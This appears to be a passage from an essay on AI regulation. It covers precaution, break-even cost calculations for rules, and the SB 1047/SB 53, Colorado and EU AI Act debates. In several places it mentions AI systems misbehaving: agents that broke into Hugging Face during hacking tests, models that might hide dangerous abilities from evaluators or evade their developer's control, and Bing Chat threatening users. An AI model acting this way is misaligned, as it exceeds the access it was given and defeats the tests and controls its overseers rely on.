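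Sunstein later proposed narrower principles that avoid this problem. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues for special precautions against catastrophic outcomes. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, he also recommends accepting some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. For example, a developer that waits six months before releasing a model's weights loses six months of use, but can still decide whether to release them. Once the weights are released, the developer can never get them back.

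Limiting precaution in this way gives clear guidance when only one course of action risks an irreversible catastrophe. It helps much less when the precaution could also do permanent damage, for example if a government used a licensing agency to entrench its own power.

Sunstein also considers "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. Strict limits on AI could mean giving up a great deal, including improvements in health and safety. A society that spent everything on eliminating possible catastrophes might also have nothing left for lesser dangers that were 90 per cent likely. He still concludes that strong protection is reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.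 Supporters and opponents of AI regulation could both accept that, because they disagree about whether waiting is imprudent.

### The break-even probability

When people cannot agree on a probability, they can calculate how high it would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A rule costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk. Its expected benefit is p × e × L, so the rule is worth its cost if p is greater than C/(eL).

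Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than the estimated cost of Covid to the United States, and a rule would remove 10 per cent of the risk. If the rule costs $1 billion, it is justified only if the catastrophe is more than 0.1 per cent likely. If it costs $10 million, that threshold falls to 0.001 per cent.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent expects either rule to prevent $100 million of losses. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent expects $50 billion. They disagree about the rule that costs $1 billion, but both should support the one that costs $10 million, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 500.

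Sunstein gives a similar example in which a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But they still have to know that the rule works. If the $10 million rule removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, its break-even probability would be 0.1 per cent, the same as for the $1 billion rule, and the sceptic should reject it.

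The thresholds fall sharply if the loss is extinction. The deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion at the value American regulators place on a life. The $1 billion rule would then be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above about one in 340,000. The sceptic should support it if 0.01 per cent is also his estimate for extinction, but many sceptics think extinction much less likely than a $10 trillion disaster. He should reject the rule if his estimate is one in a million and support it if it is one in 100,000, but nobody has a reliable way to tell these probabilities apart. Counting future generations lowers the threshold so far that almost any rule passes, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. The method is therefore most useful for disasters that humanity would survive.

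The thresholds rise again if the rule creates risks of its own. Suppose the $1 billion rule is a licensing system that gives a few companies or officials too much power, and this adds a 0.1 percentage point chance of an equally costly disaster. That is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the break-even probability for the $10 trillion catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

When a rule reduces one catastrophic risk but adds another, higher stakes no longer make it easy to justify. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the licensing rule must cut the risk of extinction by more than the 0.1 percentage points it adds to the risk of tyranny. It removes a tenth of the extinction risk, so anyone who puts that risk below 1 per cent should oppose it, however terrible extinction would be.

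### From disclosure to a pause

The same calculation can compare increasingly strict measures. The costs and effects below are invented, and the last two columns show how likely each danger would have to be for the measure to break even.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | $10 trillion disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety tests and plans | $5 million | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6.8 million |
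| Incident reporting | $20 million | 2.5% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 4.25 million |
| Independent audits | $200 million | 5% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Stricter liability | $1 billion | 5% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Licensing | $10 billion | 20% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Six-month pause | $500 billion | 25% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,700 |

For the $10 trillion disaster, the sceptic, who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, should accept disclosure and incident reporting. The worried person, who puts it at 1 in 20, should accept everything except the pause. If they hold the same estimates for extinction, the sceptic should accept everything except the pause, and the worried person should accept the pause as well.

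The table leaves out the risks that the measures themselves create. Ben puts the chance of extinction from AI this decade at 1 in 1,000, so on the table's figures he should support a pause. But if a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, adding 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 220. Ben should then oppose the pause, while Ana, at 1 in 20, should still support it.

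Narayanan and Kapoor favour disclosure and incident reporting, which help however large the risk turns out to be, and see some use for liability. They oppose licensing, and they think "extraordinary" interventions, such as a pause, need a stronger justification.

Supporters of growth would rank the measures differently. Many would rather leave AI to the existing courts than accept even a light reporting duty, because courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, while a reporting duty applies to every company from the start.

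People who put extinction first consider liability inadequate because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion creates a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $1 billion, so it has far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Safety researchers find licensing and pre-release audits more useful, because these can stop a dangerous model in time. They can support every measure in the table without supporting a pause, especially if they expect careless competitors to ignore it.

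Liability is more useful to people who put present harms first, because victims such as Robert Williams survive and can sue. These people also have good reason to support disclosure, incident reports and audits, as long as the rules cover wrongful arrests and biased hospital software as well as escaped AI agents. Many distrust licensing, which Sam Altman himself requested. But they don't always prefer mild rules. A ban on police use of facial recognition is severe for companies that sell the technology, and its supporters can justify it with documented wrongful arrests rather than a forecast. Some people with similar priorities even signed the 2023 pause letter.

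### Whether to wait for better evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several demands for evidence before regulation. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, took a milder position in 2024, arguing that governments should require strong evidence of the risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

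A government has good reasons to wait, since it may learn enough to choose a better rule and a bad rule can be hard to repeal. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed their frameworks for an earlier kind of AI and that these suit language models poorly. It recommends rules for specific applications instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the future needs protection from the law, whereas lawyers often try to write laws that will survive technological change.

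Casper and colleagues reply that governments may wait for evidence they never get, because the companies they would regulate control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that caused it. Other harms are hard to measure. For example, developers can train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but it may still associate certain groups with worse qualities.

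A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more likely to neglect warnings. Anyone who judges AI only by the disasters it has already caused could make the same mistake.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had company links that their article did not disclose. Those links are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by the mid-1960s the industry was casting doubt on strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction.

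Demands for proof can also be used against rules on present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, dismissed regulation of AI discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem. AI ethics researchers who demand proof of extinction risk may face demands for more proof of discrimination than they can supply.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it makes process rules more urgent. Their fifteen proposals include registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown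 procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

Compulsory reports can be worth their cost even to the sceptic. Suppose his estimate of 0.01 per cent reflects a 1 in 500 chance that the true risk is 5 per cent, and he otherwise expects no danger. If $10 million of reports would reveal which is right, the government could adopt the $1 billion rule only when the danger was real, for a net gain of $49 billion. A 1 in 500 chance of that gain is worth $98 million, so the reports would be worthwhile even if they prevented no harm themselves and had only a one in nine chance of revealing the truth.

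A legal duty to document risks could also remove an incentive to keep them out of writing. Lawyers warn companies that written admissions of danger may help someone sue them later, so employees have reason not to write down what they know. Companies might respond to the duty with long documents that contain little useful information, so Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's records with those of its competitors.

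Critics object that process rules are burdensome and could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded legislators. The first answer is convincing for large companies but weaker for small ones. An outside audit costs much more than a registration form, and requiring one before release also causes a delay.

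The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The seventeen researchers also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues say the seventeen did not specify what regulators should do. The main remaining dispute is whether governments should compel companies to produce the evidence.

### Duties triggered by a model's abilities

One compromise is to pass a strict rule now but apply it only if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Every developer of a large model would have to test it and report the results. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or break into a well-defended network without help, the developer would need better security and a licence before release.

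Such a law can appeal to people who expect that no model will ever trigger it. The sceptic rejects the $10 billion licensing system because he expects it to prevent only $200 million of losses. But if he sees a 1 per cent chance that any model will trigger licensing, the expected cost falls to $100 million. If every catastrophic model would trigger it, the expected benefit remains $200 million, so he should accept the law as long as the tests cost less than $100 million. The worried person gets a promise of strict regulation without having to win a political fight when the danger arrives.

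The main weakness is that the tests have to work. If they miss half of the catastrophic models, the sceptic's expected benefit falls to $100 million, which leaves nothing to pay for the tests. A developer may not try hard to find an ability that would bring new duties, and users may add tools that give a model abilities it lacked during testing. A deceptive model might hide what it can do. Testing before release also comes too late if the danger arises during the tests, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

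Governments can instead base duties on the cost of developing a model or the computing power used to train it, which are much easier to measure. Casper and colleagues agree that these are poor guides to danger, but think they may be the only workable ones until public agencies can evaluate models well. A law could use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what else a developer must do. If the computing threshold were too high, a small but dangerous model would not be tested.

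Someone also has to decide which abilities count as dangerous and how strong they must be before the duties apply. Ana would want the duties to apply early, in case the tests miss something, while Ben would wait until a model could clearly cause a disaster. They could at least argue about particular test results instead of the probability of extinction.

Rules that apply only when an AI system has dangerous abilities would do little about present harms. The facial recognition program that led police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams could not make a pathogen or break into a network. It did harm because it was inaccurate and the police trusted it, so preventing another such arrest requires a rule about how the police use the software.

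## What recent laws and proposals did for each kind of risk

Since 2024, legislators in California, Colorado and the European Union have written rules on catastrophic risk, discrimination, or both. Their decisions offer a test of two claims. The first is that people's beliefs about catastrophe decide which rules they consider proportionate, so those who fear a catastrophe support strict bills and those who doubt it oppose them. The second is that rules on catastrophe displace rules on present harms such as discrimination.

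### What California's first bill required

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), shows that it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The best models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill would apply mainly to models that did not exist yet.

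Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was obeying the law.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by an AI system acting with little human oversight. An attack that shut down a power grid could easily meet that definition without threatening humanity's survival.

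Supporters described the bill's purpose in different ways. Wiener wrote that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation", but the Assembly committee praised the bill as a strong framework for overseeing AI systems that might escape control and cause human extinction. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The bill's supporters also included California's main service workers' union and the Latino Community Foundation, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was willing to support an amended version. Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement, in which people back one measure for different reasons.

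### Opponents who doubted the danger and opponents who did not

Some opponents of SB 1047 fit the first claim well. A coalition that asked for a veto argued that the harms were "entirely theoretical", according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, similarly objected that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues to support her view that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

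Even Lofgren gave reasons other than doubts about catastrophe. She pointed out that there were no standard tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm, and she feared that developers would stop releasing open models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse. Someone who thought catastrophe likely could share both concerns. She also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

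Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer still controlled, not to copies that other people had downloaded. On missing standards, he replied that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never act. He pointed out that the bill did not include the licence requirement that Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate.

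The AI companies are a better test of the first claim, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the extinction statement. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should deal with weapons risks because it has the expertise and handles national security. On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

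Altman and Amodei may have had different private estimates of the risk, but OpenAI argued about which government should act and about keeping California's technological lead. It did not claim that the danger was small. Former employees complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. This gives some support to critics who think his warnings serve OpenAI, although a company can sincerely want a federal law and still oppose a state one.

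OpenAI also suggested that the federal government regulate frontier models and that states could deal with problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. The company was therefore asking a state to work on present harms instead of catastrophe, the opposite of what critics of extinction warnings would expect.

Some employees at the companies disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports on a letter whose signers called it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the former OpenAI safety leader Jan Leike, and Rob Keele, who was head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

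### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. His call for empirical evidence therefore does not necessarily mean that he doubted the danger.

Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might feel falsely secure if the law didn't cover them. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for important decisions or with sensitive data. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough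 and for going too far, but the two criticisms are compatible. If size is a poor guide to danger, a law based on it will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that, like the earlier bill, it applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Newsom thus accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised, which suggests that it was not his main concern. The two bills differed much more in how much they demanded.

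| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Strictest duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No, but must describe any use of outside assessors |
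| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 imposes lighter rules than SB 1047, the bill it replaced, but it refers more openly to the danger that AI safety researchers fear most. The opening findings of SB 1047 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks. Those of SB 53 add "loss of control", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. This suggests that beliefs about catastrophe don't settle which rules people consider proportionate.

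Better evidence may also have helped persuade Newsom to sign. After the veto, he relied on a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the group's final report in June 2025 endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". Newsom could therefore say he had the evidence he had asked for. Because the evidence improved and the burden fell in the same year, we cannot tell from his signature which of them persuaded him.

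SB 53 relies heavily on trust in large developers. They can face a penalty for breaking their own safety plans, but the law sets few standards for what those plans must achieve, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising little. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the limit for a first violation was 10 per cent of the model's development cost, which would have been at least $10 million.

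Without audits, it may also be hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does forbid developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published claim is untrue has something specific to report.

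The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. Nobody died or was injured, so under SB 53 OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not to deceive, so lawyers could argue about whether that exemption applied. SB 1047's broader definition would have covered any case in which a model did something no user had asked for and thereby demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Someone who wants early warning of rare disasters has good reason to prefer that version, though it would also produce more reports of incidents that turn out to be minor.

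New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as SB 1047 would have.

### Did SB 1047 displace other bills?

Lofgren was right that SB 1047 largely ignored discrimination, but California's legislature as a whole did not. Wiener explained that Congress often combines proposals into one large package, while California's legislators usually consider them one at a time. The legislators started the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration in August. Wiener listed nine, on subjects including election deepfakes, sexual images, watermarks and automated decisions.

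Newsom signed many of these bills. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that he approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, and that the AI bills he signed mainly concerned deepfakes and people's digital likenesses. When he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, he justified the veto partly by citing more than a dozen such laws on "specific, known risks" as evidence that California was already acting.

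These numbers make it unlikely that SB 1047 used up California's legislative time, but 17 laws on some present harms do not show that all present harms got enough attention. One of the nine bills on Wiener's list would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools, which is much closer to the hospital audit than a law on deepfakes is, but it did not become law that year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote that bill, also chaired the committee that rewrote SB 1047 in a long hearing document, so a critic could reasonably ask what else her staff might have done with that time.

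Opposition from technology companies could be a simpler explanation for some of the failures. Wiener wrote that several of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms. If the same lobbyists resist both kinds of bill, either kind can fail without the other displacing it. To show displacement, a critic would need to identify a discrimination bill that lost votes, hearings or staff to SB 1047. Neither Lofgren nor the other members of Congress who criticised SB 1047's focus on extreme risks did so.

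### How Colorado weakened its law on discrimination

Colorado is a harder case for anyone who doubts displacement, because it passed a strict law against discrimination by AI systems and then repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024. It covered systems used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a programme to manage that risk, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

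Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says all four duties are gone. The replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, requires a company to tell people when software will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a trained human to reconsider the decision, but the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

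The hospital software described earlier missed 200 patients in one ethnic group and 400 in another. Under the new law, each of those 600 patients could learn that software had influenced the decision and ask a doctor to look again, but none could tell from her own records that the software missed one group twice as often. The old law's yearly assessment would have required the hospital to look for the risk of such a pattern. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the campaign group EPIC, therefore had good reason to complain that the legislature was removing important safety and testing requirements.

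PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favourably, as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. This is partly right, since a rejected job applicant may find an explanation and a second look more useful than an assessment she never sees. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law expressly protects employees and job applicants, whom Colorado's privacy law mostly leaves out. It also voids contract terms that would let a company pass on liability for its own discrimination. But the new law is weaker against discrimination because it no longer requires companies to look for it. The seven areas the law covers do not include policing, so it would probably not have helped Robert Williams.

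The recorded reasons for rewriting Colorado's law have little to do with extinction. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it. After they failed to agree in 2025, he appointed a working group, and they adopted its proposal with few changes. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, companies worried about costs and burdens, and many people in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time.

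Pressure also came from outside the state. xAI challenged the original law in federal court, and in April 2026 the court approved a joint request to suspend enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says that a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws complicated matters. Two years before the lawsuit, xAI's head of legal, Keele, had signed the letter from individual employees supporting SB 1047. Critics could see this as a sign that people in the industry find rules on catastrophe easier to accept than rules on discrimination. But Keele was only one signatory, and the lawsuit is little evidence of why Colorado's legislators changed their minds.

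After the rewrite, Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in October, including rules on what counts as meaningful human review. Business groups then asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order temporarily prevents the attorney general from enforcing it, so companies may have to comply with the law before it can be enforced.

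California's legislation on catastrophic risk and Colorado's on discrimination followed similar paths. In each state, legislators passed a demanding bill, the governor had reservations, and companies warned that they might leave. A working group then studied the problem, and the legislature passed a lighter law based mostly on disclosure. California dropped audits and the ban on dangerous releases, while Colorado dropped impact assessments and the duty of care. Opposition to costly regulation explains both changes better than the idea that concern about catastrophe drew support away from work on discrimination. If it had, the rules on catastrophe should have become stricter as the rules on discrimination became weaker.

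The two kinds of risk did not end up in the same position. California, which had no law on frontier models in 2024, now has one, while Colorado has replaced its strict law on discrimination with a weaker one. Colorado's change is a loss for people who put present harms first. But the two legislatures have separate members, staff and timetables, so California's work on catastrophic risk could hardly have taken time from Colorado's work on discrimination.

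### Europe delayed one half of its AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a better test of whether displacement happens in legislation, because it covers both kinds of risk and one set of institutions has to carry it out.

Part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing job or loan applicants and some kinds of policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. An employer that buys software to rank applicants would benefit from the provider's checks but would also have its own duties, such as assigning a competent person to supervise the software.

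Another part of the Act deals with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice, which helps developers comply, covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes damage to fundamental rights, so these duties cover more than catastrophic risks.

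| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

An amending law known as the Omnibus added sixteen months to the wait for protection from biased hiring software, while the European Commission can already enforce the rules on the most powerful models. A critic such as Whittaker, who objects when society asks people already suffering harm to wait, could see this timetable as an example of concern about future risks displacing action on present harms.

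The European Commission's stated reasons do not support that reading. When it proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had been able to use their code of practice since the summer of 2025. The Commission presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules, which also included proposals to loosen rules on personal data and website cookies, and worry about AI catastrophe would not explain the changes to cookie rules.

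The rules on models with systemic risk apply only to the few developers that can afford to train them, while the rules on high-risk uses apply to employers, banks and hospitals in every member state. A government that wants to relieve as many businesses as possible will therefore delay the rules on high-risk uses, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

These are the official reasons, and there may be others. The late standards could reflect priorities, if officials or experts who might have finished them were working on general-purpose models instead. Researchers could check this by comparing how many people worked on each part of the Act and whether any of them moved from one to the other. Without such evidence, the delay is much better evidence of a general push to deregulate than of displacement. Even if deregulation is the reason, the delay still leaves job applicants without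 the protection they were promised.

### The argument about slowing down

In 2026 the dispute moved beyond disclosure and audits to how fast companies should develop AI. In their July letter, employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace. In September Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of frontier AI.

Supporting tools to control the pace of AI development requires a weaker belief than supporting a slowdown now. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent might want a government to be able to slow development in case evidence of danger grows, much as Sunstein would accept a small loss to keep an option open. To support a slowdown now, she would also have to believe that the danger is fairly close, that researchers would use the extra time well, and that less careful competitors would slow down too. Ana and Ben could therefore both sign the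 employees' letter and still disagree about Amodei's essay.

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies, depends on the companies keeping their promises without legal penalties. That may be enough for people who think catastrophe unlikely, because a broken promise would probably do little damage, but people who think it likely need more confidence in the companies. Wiener had already argued after the 2024 veto that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In SB 53, California's legislature made a milder criticism, acknowledging that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans but finding that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

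President Trump objects to slowing the industry and prefers to rely on the courts, which can deal with fraud or a wrongful arrest but not with extinction. Someone could accept that weakness and still oppose a slowdown because they think extinction is very unlikely or fear that China would take the lead.

Trump opposes rules about catastrophe, and his administration has also challenged state AI laws that address other harms, such as Colorado's. Slowing or pausing the training of larger models would do little for the people Colorado's law was meant to protect, such as job applicants, because the software that ranks them is already in use and would keep running.
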